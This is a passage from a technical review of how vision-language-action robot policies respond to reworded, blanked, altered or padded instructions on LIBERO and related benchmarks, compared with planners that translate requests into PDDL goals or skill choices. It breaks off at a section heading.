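People usually collect robot demonstrations by setting up a scene and repeating one task in it many times. In the training data, a given arrangement of objects is then always followed by the same series of movements, so the network can learn to produce those movements from the image alone. Fang and colleagues, among others, call this a vision shortcut.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested whether a VLA could learn LIBERO's tasks with the instructions hidden throughout training. This shows whether the training data made words necessary, which blanking the instructions of a finished model can't show. The model trained without language scored 90.2% on LIBERO-Spatial (97.8% with language), 99.6% on LIBERO-Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on LIBERO-Long (92.0%). On LIBERO-Goal, it scored 9.8%, compared with 97.4% with language. Lian and colleagues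 attribute the contrast to the other three suites having only one task per scene.

They also express the argument in terms of information. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once someone has seen the image. The information that instructions and actions share, beyond what the image already provides, is

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

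If a scene always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, is zero, so the instruction adds no information about which action to take. A network that ignores the words can then match the demonstrations as well as one that uses them, and training doesn't favour either. In LIBERO-Goal, ten instructions are equally likely in the same scene, so H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a network has to use the words to match the demonstrations.

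The inequality describes the data, but it doesn't prove that a network will ignore language. A pretrained model may keep some of its earlier ability to connect words with objects even when fine-tuning never rewards it.

The shortcut also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, Lian and colleagues' model scored 44.6% without language and 47.8% with it. They also trained on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of recordings from real robots, where the average error in predicting actions was 0.13 without language and 0.08 with it. The error without language was about 60% higher, so the words did help, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable. A visual shortcut can only work in scenes that look like the training scenes, and the network trained without language succeeded almost 0% of the time in SimplerEnv, a simulator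 whose scenes look different from the recordings.

### Changing the goal

Changing the goal in an instruction is a more direct test than removing the words, because the instruction stays normal and the correct behaviour is known. Fei and colleagues changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in view. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to keep picking up the original object. This rules out the explanation that OpenVLA-OFT is stable under rewording because it understands the instructions.

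Hou and Zhao did the same on a larger scale. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, checked in the simulator that each was physically possible, and ran π0.5 on these and on 40 original tasks, 20 times each. It succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed in the instruction | New tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
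| The destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| The description that picks out one of several identical objects | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, from moving a bowl to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts when the destination changed. When the object changed, its success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task, which Hou and Zhao attribute to some new instructions happening to resemble trained ones. In LIBERO-Goal scenes, where training forces a model to tell ten instructions apart, π0.5 completed 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks but only 30.0% at the new ones, so such training doesn't ensure that a model can follow a new instruction.

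The results are similar on *LIBERO-Gen*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026 in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. The paper describes models that do not respond to changes in meaning but fail after trivial changes to the surroundings.

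However, a robot may also fail a new task because it can't perform the required movement. Twelve of Hou and Zhao's thirteen destination tasks use LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where every demonstration ends with a bowl on the plate. A robot might understand "stove" and still be unable to carry the bowl there from an unfamiliar starting point, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that it ignored the instruction.

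To test whether a robot was ignoring the words, Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. For each attempt, they recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether it touched the object from the scene's original training task. They also recorded whether the robot completed each of the two tasks.

| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the trained object | Completed the requested task | Completed the trained task |
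|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the wrong task in nearly four attempts out of five, so clumsiness cannot explain these results. π0 lost 33.2 points under rewording in Fei and colleagues' tests, and it mostly failed when Fang and colleagues took its instructions away. But when they named a new goal, it was nearly five times as likely to complete the old task as the requested one. That places it in the bottom right of the table of four results, at least in these scenes. Its movements depend on the text, but the text often doesn't direct them to the right object.

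Fang and colleagues also took 15 of their new tasks and removed the trained object from each scene, without changing the instruction. Averaged over the three models, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. This suggests that the models were able to find and move the requested object in many cases where they had previously gone to the familiar one. Maps of π0.5's grasps fit this account. The grasps clustered around the trained object when there was no instruction, but spread over both the trained object and the named one when there was a new instruction, so the words influenced the grasps but often not enough to override what was in the scene.

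The same thing happened with a physical arm. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In a scene with three identical white cups, the main task used the middle cup. The robot touched the left cup in 20% of attempts when asked for it, and the right cup in 30%. In another scene, they asked for a cube that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. The robot succeeded half the time, and in four of its five failures it pursued a familiar task instead. These figures are rough because they rest on ten attempts per instruction, but they show that the shortcut also occurs outside simulation.

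### Why do benchmarks disagree about rewording?

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 robot policies on eight tasks, two from each of the four suites, and found that paraphrasing the instruction lowered average success only from 89.5% to 87.0%. For 15 of the 17 policies, language was the easiest of the six categories of change that the benchmark sets up before an attempt begins. LIBERO-Para, by contrast, found large drops in models of the same kind. Three differences between the tests might explain the discrepancy.

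The two benchmarks also use different tasks. LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, while six of the eight tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* come from the other suites, where it often does. OpenVLA-OFT scores 98.2% on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction, so its success there with a paraphrased instruction isn't evidence that it understood the paraphrase. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes its eight tasks as held out, but this refers to its own additional training, and the tested models may already have learned all eight.

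The choice of tasks can't be the whole explanation, because most policies also coped with paraphrases of the two LIBERO-Goal tasks. In one task, the robot must put a bowl in the top drawer, and in the other, it must put the cream cheese on the bowl. A policy that ignored the words would do the same thing both times and could average at most about 50%. Sixteen of the 17 policies did better than that. Their overall average was 81.7%, against 82.5% when the instruction was normal and only the texture of the table had changed. The policies were therefore using the words on these tasks, and paraphrasing barely affected their performance.

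π0.5 succeeded in 96.7% of attempts with the paraphrased LIBERO-Goal tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, but on LIBERO-Para it pursued the wrong goal in about a quarter of its attempts, by Kim and colleagues' measure. Both figures come from LIBERO-Goal, so the type of scene can't explain the gap. The most plausible cause is that LIBERO-Para's paraphrases are harder to interpret. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* reports that 79% of the 4,092 paraphrases in LIBERO-Para change how the instruction refers to an object. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires a paraphrase to keep the goal, the objects referred to and the order of actions, and its test set has room for only about one paraphrase per task. However, two tasks are a small sample, and the two studies may have used differently trained versions of π0.5.

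A proper test would run both sets of paraphrases on the same tasks and models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* comes closest because it tests the same models on LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-Plus, and it reports a gap of about 13 points between the two. But LIBERO-Plus draws on all four suites, so the scenes changed along with the wordings, and it is unknown how much of the gap comes from each.

In a newer benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on all 40 tasks of the four suites, with paraphrases, vague instructions, typing errors and distracting extra text. On average, the models kept 56.4% of their normal success. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success under every language change except distracting text, whereas it kept 97% under the paraphrases in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Both benchmarks give the four suites equal weight, so the mix of suites can't explain the difference.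 The wordings in *LIBERO-MOR* may be harsher, but the testing procedure may also contribute. One model in *LIBERO-MOR* kept about 68% of its success under mild, medium and strong motion blur alike, which suggests that some of the loss has little to do with the severity of the change.

The distracting text had a much clearer effect. It reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.4% of its normal success, and even the mildest version made the model fail almost every time. A second model, AVA-VLA, fell to 1.6% under the mildest version, while the other five kept roughly 60% to 73%. Although OpenVLA-OFT can complete many LIBERO tasks in familiar scenes with no instruction, the text it receives still affects it, and adding irrelevant words to the correct instruction can make it fail.

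## What happens when a familiar task is reworded?

Kim and colleagues built LIBERO-Para on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. They left the tasks and scene unchanged and produced 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions, about 400 for each.

The paraphrases change an instruction's reference to an object, its wording of the action, or both. The reference to an object, such as "stove", can change in three ways: an added description ("gas stove"), a common synonym ("cooker") or a substitute that works in context ("cooktop"). The wording of the action can change in ten ways: an added adverb, two kinds of verb synonym, two kinds of restructured sentence, and five directive types adapted from Ervin-Tripp. Including the 30 combinations, there are 43 types of paraphrase, most of them with close to 100 sentences. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the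 object changes and the action changes separately, checked them, and then merged the ones that passed. For example, "Turn on the cooktop" and "could you turn on the stove?" would merge into "could you turn on the cooktop?".

Kim and colleagues tested seven model configurations. Two are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned only on LIBERO-Goal and the other on all four LIBERO suites. Another two are versions of π0.5, one of them fine-tuned with its vision-language model frozen. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last two columns separate paraphrases that rename an object from those that don't.

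| Model | Parameters (billions) | Canonical | All paraphrases | Object names kept | Object renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 89.4 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 88.5 | 56.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (Goal only) | 7.5 | 97.9 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (four suites) | 7.5 | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 39.4 |
| X-VLA | 0.9 | 97.8 | 62.1 | 80.2 | 46.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 | 98.2 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 29.1 |
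| π0.5 (frozen) | 3.3 | 78.6 | 39.1 | 50.0 | 30.2 |

Every model did worse on the paraphrases, by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Canonical scores did not predict the size of the drop. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and VLA-Adapter had the two highest canonical scores, but Xiaomi-Robotics-0 dropped the least and VLA-Adapter the most. VLA-Adapter is the smallest model and the only one without pretraining on robot data, and either could explain its large drop.

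*IndustrialVLA-Bench* reproduced both scores to within half a point, reporting 71.3% for π0.5 and 75.7% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on the same sentences. Four other released models scored between 51.2% and 82.2%. The best of them, UnifoLM-VLA-0, scored 15.5 points lower than it did on LIBERO-Goal. The worst, FastWAM, which learns to predict video as well as actions, scored 45.3 points lower than it did on LIBERO-Goal.

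Instructions in a benchmark can also be reworded by accident. *CoBoVLA* points out that some copies of LIBERO read the instruction from a different field of the task file, which rewords five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. One becomes "open the middle layer of the drawer". On those five tasks, the small model SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with the standard instructions and 11 of 50 with the reworded ones.

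### Object names matter more than verbs

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about 90% of the time when the paraphrase kept the object names, even though most of those paraphrases changed the verb, the grammar or the directness of the request. When an object was renamed, the model's success rate fell to about 40%. All seven models show this gap, which ranges from 19.8 to 51.0 percentage points. The frozen π0.5 has the smallest gap only because its success rate was already low before objects were renamed. Renaming objects reduced its success rate by 40% of its earlier value, compared with 37% for the ordinary π0.5.

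So the overall drop depends heavily on how often the test renames objects, which LIBERO-Para does in 52% of its sentences. If it did so in only 10%, the same Goal-only OpenVLA-OFT model would score about 85% instead of 65%.

Rewording the action had a smaller effect, which grew as requests became less direct. Averaged over the seven models, success was 82.7% when the action kept its original wording. It was 65% to 70% with an extra adverb or a different verb, and 57% to 64% for restructured sentences, need statements, permission requests and "could you" questions. For hints and for questions that never state the request, it was 48%. All of these averages include sentences that also rename an object, so they understate success when only the action is slightly reworded. With only an added adverb, success was 90.8%. The hardest combination was a hint with a common synonym for the object, where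 success was 30.4%. Some of those failures are excusable, since human judges also disagreed most about the indirect forms.

Kim and colleagues suggest that verbs matter less because a robot at a table can do only a few things, and most objects allow only one or two of them. Verbs matter even less in LIBERO-Goal because no two of its ten instructions contain the same set of nouns. For example, only one instruction contains both "bowl" and "stove". A model could therefore identify the task while ignoring every verb, so the benchmark can't show whether these models understand verbs. Verbs would matter more in a kitchen where people ask the robot to turn the stove off as well as on.

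### Do more tasks or a frozen language model help?

Training on more tasks did not make OpenVLA-OFT noticeably less sensitive to wording. One version was trained on four times as many tasks as the other, but their performance dropped by almost the same amount, 32.4 and 33.2 points. This may be because each extra task came with only one standard sentence, so the larger training set still had no alternative wordings for any task.

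Fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences might damage what a model has learned about synonyms, in which case freezing its vision-language model should help. Kim and colleagues also trained a frozen π0.5, in which fine-tuning changed only the action expert, a smaller network that generates the movements. It performed worse than the ordinary π0.5 on both canonical and paraphrased instructions. The frozen model kept half of its canonical success under paraphrase, while the ordinary one kept 73%.

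This doesn't show that fine-tuning is harmless to the model's language ability. The frozen part also processes the camera images, so freezing it may have stopped the model from adapting to LIBERO's simulated images. And the frozen weights came from π0.5's own robot pretraining, which could already have weakened some of the language ability the experiment was supposed to protect.

### Are these failures of understanding?

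Kim and colleagues classified 79.5% to 95.5% of each model's failures as planning-level by comparing the gripper's path with the paths of successful attempts. They built a separate reference path for every model and task, and compared only the gripper's position, not its orientation or whether it was open. They also cut each path off at the length of the longest successful attempt, so that a robot wasn't penalised for wandering at the end of a long failed attempt.

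The method may overstate the share of planning-level failures because it assumes that a robot with the right goal stays close to the usual path. As a rough check, if the classification is right, reworded attempts that stay near that path should fail about as often as attempts with canonical instructions, since the robot has the right goal in both. For π0.5, the published rates are 3.3% and 2.4%. For the frozen version, they are 24% and 21%, so its many execution errors probably reflect general clumsiness rather than the rewording. The rates are also close for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and both versions of OpenVLA-OFT. But X-VLA and VLA-Adapter failed about 8% of the time on the usual path and only 2% of the time with canonical instructions. Rewording may disturb these two models' movements even when they have identified the task.

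*CoBoVLA* provides more direct evidence. Its system converts the instruction into a short series of codes that people can read as the robot's goal, and these codes determine what the robot does. In one run through all the LIBERO-Para sentences, 181 produced the codes for a different LIBERO-Goal task, and the robot carried out that other task in 175 of those cases. Many of these errors came from a single noun. Of the 34 paraphrases of "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" that called the cabinet a "sideboard", 32 produced the codes for putting the bowl on the plate.

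Misunderstandings accounted for 59.7% of this system's failures, well below the shares that Kim and colleagues report. The figures needn't match, because this system is built differently and fails 8.6% of the time even with canonical instructions. But its failures still confirm that a new noun can lead a robot to carry out the wrong task from start to finish.

### Crowdworkers' paraphrases

A language model wrote all of LIBERO-Para's sentences, but *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, used paraphrases written by people. The researchers asked crowdworkers who had passed an English test to imagine giving a task to a physical robot and to rewrite the instruction in their own words. Five people reworded each instruction, and the researchers discarded any version that changed the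 meaning. The table shows success rates in percent, first with the original instructions and then with the crowdworkers' versions. OpenVLA here is the original model, and UniAct is a much smaller one.

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA | UniAct | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.3 → 58.0 | 79.0 → 50.5 | 96.7 → 88.0 |
| Object | 87.3 → 80.0 | 86.5 → 44.6 | 97.5 → 89.7 |
| Goal | 77.5 → 58.2 | 67.5 → 41.7 | 91.5 → 78.5 |
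| Long | 51.7 → 36.0 | 46.5 → 18.8 | 88.5 → 79.3 |

They tested a fourth model, MoDE, only on LIBERO-Long, where it fell from 95.5% to 90.9%. A fifth, LLARP, controls a robot that fetches objects around a simulated home in Habitat 2.0. LLARP fell from 98.3% to 83.7%, although its training instructions were more varied than LIBERO's. The average loss over all 14 comparisons is 18 points. Each figure comes from about 150 attempts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

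π0 lost the most on LIBERO-Goal, as one would expect if the scene helps it in the other suites. UniAct doesn't fit this pattern. It lost 42 points on LIBERO-Object, where a robot can often succeed without reading the instruction at all. Perhaps unfamiliar words disrupted its movements, as distracting text did to OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-MOR.

### Irrelevant remarks

People also say things to a robot that have nothing to do with the task. Moskalenko and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write six kinds of irrelevant text and added them before or after the original instruction. The examples in the table are from LIBERO, and the figures are success rates in percent.

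| Added text | Example | OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | π0, LIBERO-Goal | LLARP, Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.5 | 91.5 | 98.3 |
| One linking word | moreover | 67.6 | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| 3–5 unrelated words | nostalgia strikes after dinner | 43.5 | 77.9 | 90.8 |
| 7–10 unrelated words | the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy | 18.9 | 44.8 | 60.7 |
| Fact about an object | screwdriver tightens screws | 30.4 | 68.8 | 89.8 |
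| Command the robot can't carry out | bite into the soft plum | 28.0 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Location of an object | the bowl is in the basket | 25.5 | 55.6 | 46.2 |

Scores fell more when the remarks were longer or resembled instructions. LLARP lost only 7.5 points when the remark was a few unrelated words, but 52 points when it described where some other object was. A few unrelated words lowered OpenVLA's score on LIBERO-Goal by 34 points, although Moskalenko and colleagues describe the models as fairly robust to random remarks, with losses within 10%.

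Some of these inputs are unlike anything a person would say. LIBERO's instructions have no punctuation, so the added text has none either, which produces sentences like "the bowl is in the basket put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". The impossible commands are also ambiguous, since it isn't clear that a robot given two commands should ignore one of them.

Videos of the attempts suggest that the added text changed what the robots were trying to do. With ordinary instructions, OpenVLA and π0 usually went for the right object, and when they failed, it tended to be later, while moving it. With irrelevant text added, they sometimes went for the wrong object immediately. When π0 received "turn on the stove" along with a long remark, it picked up a cup. LLARP had to find a lid, but after a remark about an apple on the sofa, it went to the sofa, found no lid there, and began picking up other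 objects. Moskalenko and colleagues don't count how often this happened, so the videos are only examples of the problem.

They also tried having a language model delete the irrelevant text before the robot received the instruction. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this recovered nearly all of the lost success on LIBERO, though the prompt made the job easier by including examples of the same kinds of remark as the test. The model also occasionally made mistakes, such as shortening "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it" to just the second half. Filtering did almost nothing for the crowdworkers' paraphrases, with OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Goal rising from 58.2% to 59.2%. Those sentences contained little to delete, and the filter left the unfamiliar words in place.

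### How much can one word matter?

Watts and Cui studied much smaller changes, comparing wordings that differ by a single edit. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0 on SIMPLER, a simulator in which a robot arm does tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The π0 model they tested had already been fine-tuned on rephrased instructions, a standard remedy for sensitivity to wording.

Some rewordings had very large effects. Replacing "stove" with "hot plate" cut π0.5's success rate from 100% to 2%. On one task, π0.5 succeeded in every attempt with "fire up the stove" but in only 6% with "turn on the stove". The 6% is odd because "turn on the stove" is a canonical LIBERO instruction that π0.5 normally follows well, so the effect of a phrase presumably depends on the scene too. π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" but only 8% of the time without the word "purple".

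A few patterns held across tasks. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's score by 19 points and π0.5's by 56. General words such as "can", "drink" and "thing" led to worse results than the object's everyday name, even when that name never appeared in the training data. Other effects reversed from one task to the next. Calling the eggplant "purple" raised the score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

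Watts and Cui did not correct for the number of pairs they tested, so the size of a swing matters. For success rates near 50%, a swing on π0.5 would need to be about 39 points to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The swings for "hot plate" and for "dish" on π0.5 are well above that threshold. A swing of around 20 points would not be significant, so the 19-point effect of "dish" on π0 is convincing mainly because the same word also hurt π0.5.

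Another reason for caution is that a language model proposed the pairs after seeing earlier scores, so it could look for wordings that seemed likely to differ. On fine-tuned tasks, 44% of pairs had a significant swing, but the share among all small edits could be different. The contrast with other tasks, where the figure was 5%, is more informative because the same search produced both numbers.

A separate test on 28 LIBERO tasks shows the same contrast. On ten tasks from its fine-tuning data, π0.5 scored 97% with canonical instructions and 47% with deliberately convoluted ones. On 18 tasks outside that data, it scored 52% and 48%. Watts and Cui suggest that the model responds to language only where it was trained to. On the unfamiliar tasks, it may have relied mostly on visual input, which would succeed about half the time whatever the instruction. Wording still had some effect on these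 tasks, since the best phrases the researchers found raised success to 66%.

### Are new tasks hard, or just badly worded?

Watts and Cui divided twelve tasks into five whose canonical instructions contain only nouns from the training data and seven whose instructions contain at least one new noun. With the canonical instructions, π0 did 21 points better on the first group. Surprisingly, the gap shrank to 3 points when each task used the best phrase found in their search.

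So π0 could often perform the movements for a task with an unfamiliar object, and its main difficulty was identifying the object. A researcher who tested only the canonical instructions might have concluded that the robot lacked the skill. Twelve tasks are a small sample, though, and the seven new tasks may not be typical of what people would ask for.

The search for the best phrases also took as many as 1,728 simulated attempts per sentence, which is too many to run every time someone speaks to a robot.

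### Rewriting instructions before the robot sees them

Watts and Cui therefore tried to extract general rules from the results, so that a language model could improve an instruction for a new task without trial runs. They first gathered scores for 5,453 combinations of task and phrase. Eight of the tasks could run in the simulator, where they measured success rates directly. For about 200 others, they had only recordings of demonstrations, so they measured how closely π0's predicted gripper movements matched the recording. This substitute measure correlated with actual success at 0.54.

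They then had Claude turn the scores into lists of 10 to 20 rules. One rule is to keep "plate" and never swap it for "dish", and another is to change "onto" to "on". When a new instruction arrives, one model describes how it relates to the scene, and another applies the rules and rewrites it. π0 stays frozen and receives only the rewritten sentence. The rewriting process takes about 4 to 20 seconds and runs once per task.

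The researchers say that none of the twelve test tasks contributed to the rules. But their total of 228 evidence tasks only adds up if it includes those twelve, so the total is probably a mistake.

The rules improved success by 16% to 27% in relative terms, but from a low starting point. The table shows the gains in percentage points. Each range covers three rewriting models, and the last column compares their results with those of the same models using a single generic rule.

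| Instructions | Success without rewriting | Gain from rewriting with the rules | Gain over rewriting without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately convoluted | 24.5% | 6.0–6.5 points | 5.7–7.0 points |
| From people | 23.0% | 4.7–5.8 points | 1.6–2.8 points |
| Natural, from a vision-language model | 26.0% | 4.2–5.3 points | 1.4–2.1 points |

Even with the rules, the robot failed about 70% of the time. For convoluted instructions, essentially all of the gain came from the rules, since rewriting without them didn't help. For ordinary instructions, usually at least half of the gain came from having a language model rewrite the sentence, even without the rules, and one of the three rewriting models showed no significant benefit from the rules.

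Rewriting can also make a good instruction worse. Rewriting without the rules lowered success on the canonical instructions from 36.1% to 30.5%, though with only twelve such instructions the drop could be due to chance.

A repeat of the experiment with π0.5 on LIBERO started from a much higher success rate. The rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on ten tasks from the fine-tuning data but made no difference on ten others. Much of the improvement seems to come from a few words. Changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on about nine of the 200 test phrases, enough to account for nearly all of the average gain. The rules therefore look more like a short list of synonyms that π0.5 handles badly than a general description of how it processes language.

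### What do people's own words add?

The three studies used different models and reworded instructions in different ways, but all found that robots often fail at tasks they can perform under another wording. LIBERO-Para and the single-edit tests point to nouns as the main problem. The path comparisons and the videos of irrelevant remarks suggest that robots often go wrong at the start, by choosing the wrong object or place.

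All three studies also used only simulation. A model that misinterprets "dish" in simulation will probably do so in a real kitchen too, because the text input is the same. But the size of the effect could change, since even in simulation a word that improves performance in one scene can reduce it in another.

Crowdworkers' rewordings also caused substantial losses in performance, so unnatural sentences written by a language model, such as "Situate the container on top of the storage unit," can't be the only reason models failed on LIBERO-Para. On average, the crowdworkers' sentences were about as difficult as paraphrases from the language model DeepSeek V3. They were harder in six of 13 direct comparisons and easier in seven.

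The largest difference was in Habitat, where LLARP scored 97.4% with DeepSeek's paraphrases and 83.7% with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers varied more in how they described places and actions. A test that used only DeepSeek's paraphrases would have missed almost all of this weakness.

The crowdworkers' wording also shows which types of paraphrase are common. They often added polite words such as "please" and "could", and they used many synonyms. LIBERO-Para instead has roughly equal numbers of each type of paraphrase, so its results don't estimate how often a robot would fail in someone's home.

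We can't get that estimate from the human data yet either. The crowdworkers saw the original instruction and may have reused its nouns, which would make their versions too easy. The volunteers who worded requests for Watts and Cui had to choose their own nouns, but the robot they instructed failed most of the time even with canonical instructions. We could get a better estimate by giving requests like theirs to a model as capable as π0.5, in scenes where it has to rely on the words.

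## Do planners that write out a goal or plan cope better with rewording?

A planner that writes out a goal or plan may cope better with rewording for two reasons. Its language model usually hasn't been trained further on a small set of robot commands, so it hasn't overfitted to their exact wording. It also has to express every request with a fixed set of predicates or skills, so "turn on the stove", "switch on the hob" and "fire up the stove" can all become the same goal before the robot moves. The goal may still be wrong, however, or the robot's controller may fail to carry it out correctly.

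### From an English request to a plan

A goal translator works with two PDDL files. The domain file holds the predicates and actions, and the problem file lists the objects present, the initial state and the goal. The language model writes only the goal. (For requests about order, some systems translate into linear temporal logic instead.)

Suppose a gold block and a red block are lying on a table, and someone asks for a stack of "the red block and the gold block, from bottom to top". The correct goal is

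`(and (ontable red_block) (on gold_block red_block) (clear gold_block))`

where `clear` means that nothing is on top of the block. The planning program finds a plan with two steps, which are to pick up the gold block and stack it on the red one.

Now suppose the person describes the same stack as "the gold block and the red block, from top to bottom". A translator that always treats the first block in a list as the bottom one will write

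`(and (ontable gold_block) (on red_block gold_block) (clear red_block))`

This goal is valid PDDL, refers only to existing blocks and describes a possible stack. The planning program again finds a two-step plan, and the robot builds the stack upside down.

In an early study by Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, GPT-3.5's accuracy depended on how the instructions described the arrangement of blocks. When they gave each block's position separately, as in "the green block is on top of the black block", 98.7% of 300 translations were correct. When they listed the blocks in order, only 52.2% of 600 were correct, because the model put the blocks in the wrong order if the list ran from top to bottom.

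The same study tested synonyms with 100 household requests in which the instruction used a different word from the object list, such as "couch" for an object called Sofa1. The model translated all 100 correctly. VLAs perform much worse when an object gets a new name, but their task is harder. A translator only has to match "couch" with a name in a list, whereas a VLA also has to find the couch in an image.

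Translators can also depend on the example in their prompt, which plays a role similar to training data. For stacks of 12 blocks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 32% of the time when its one example had four blocks and 99% when the example had 12. It sometimes copied the number of stacks from the example when the request gave a different number.

Other wrong goals came from instructions that left something unsaid. The model handled "Put Book5 next to Book4. Do not move Book4" correctly in 99 of 100 cases. Without the second sentence, it wrote goals that moved both books to a new place, which fits the wording but is probably not what the person wanted. When asked to put two oranges on a table in a scene with no oranges, it made up Orange_1 and Orange_2. A planning program with its own list of objects would reject the invented oranges, but it would accept the goal that moves both books.

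### How accurate are newer translators?

Translating a whole problem is harder than translating a goal. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) gave 20 language models 13,203 descriptions and asked for complete problem files, including the objects and the initial state. The best model, the largest Llama 3.1, reproduced the intended problem about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini wrote valid PDDL more often than any other model but was among the worst at describing the right problem.

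A robot's translator seldom has to do all of this, because the robot can get the objects and the initial state from its sensors or a map. In the September 2026 comparison by Balyo and colleagues, the models wrote only the goal. Six models, released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, received 90 requests. The available predicates could express the goal in 45 of them, and in the other 45 the model was supposed to answer that the goal could not be expressed. The models got 92% to 96% right, so only about three requests separated the best from the worst. Most errors were misjudgments about whether the goal could be expressed. Judging by the published counts, no model wrote more than about two wrong goals for the 45 expressible requests.

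These results are encouraging, but the requests came from employees of a company that tests video games, and none was meant for a robot. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of them, including requests like "Eliminate bot b1". Many others used the exact names in the domain file, such as "Park car_00 at curb_0", which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Several requests word the same parking arrangement differently, but Balyo and colleagues don't report separate results for these. Their study shows that translators can be accurate on informal requests, but not how much their accuracy varies when the same request is reworded.

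### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan, from 2022, multiplies a language model's rating of each skill by the skill's estimated chance of success. With i for the instruction, s for the current state and ℓ for the skill's label, Ahn and colleagues have the robot choose the skill with the highest value of

p(ℓ | i) × p(success | s, ℓ)

The first factor comes from a language model called PaLM, and the second comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward equals the probability of success.

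For example, someone says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" PaLM might give a score of 0.5 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". If no sponge is in view, the chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. (These numbers are invented.)

Only the first factor depends on the instruction. The second can stop the robot from acting on a misinterpretation that would require something impossible, but it can't help the robot choose between an apple and an orange that are both within reach.

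The controller that moves the arm also never receives the user's sentence, only the label of the chosen skill, worded as it was in training. Ahn and colleagues tested how much this matters with 15 requests that each needed just one skill, such as "Let go of the coke can". SayCan carried out all of them. A controller given the user's sentence directly carried out none, and a controller given the most similar known command instead carried out 60%. This is some of the best evidence that an explicit intermediate step can help a robot cope with unfamiliar wording. However, the controller was much less capable with language than current VLAs, which often succeed with reworded instructions.

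The full evaluation covered 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each execution, and at least two had to approve it.

| Type of instruction | Example | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | Let go of the coke can | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract noun | Bring me a fruit | 67% | 47% |
| Abstract verb | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% | 93% |
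| Structured version of the verb requests | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 87% |
| Dependent on the current state | Put the coke on the counter | 64% | 55% |
| Crowdsourced | My favorite drink is redbull, bring one | 87% | 87% |
| Many steps | I spilled my coke on the table, throw it away and bring me something to clean | 73% | 47% |
| All | | 84% | 74% |

Unusual verbs did not hurt performance. The verb requests and their structured versions asked for the same tasks, and their scores differed by 7 points, which is one instruction out of 15. Abstract nouns were harder, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to the robot having 20 objects and places to choose from but only six verbs. Planning success hardly changed when they translated requests into Chinese, French and Spanish. The system handled negation poorly, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", but improved when the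 language model wrote an explanation before choosing a skill.

### Does the robot succeed under every wording?

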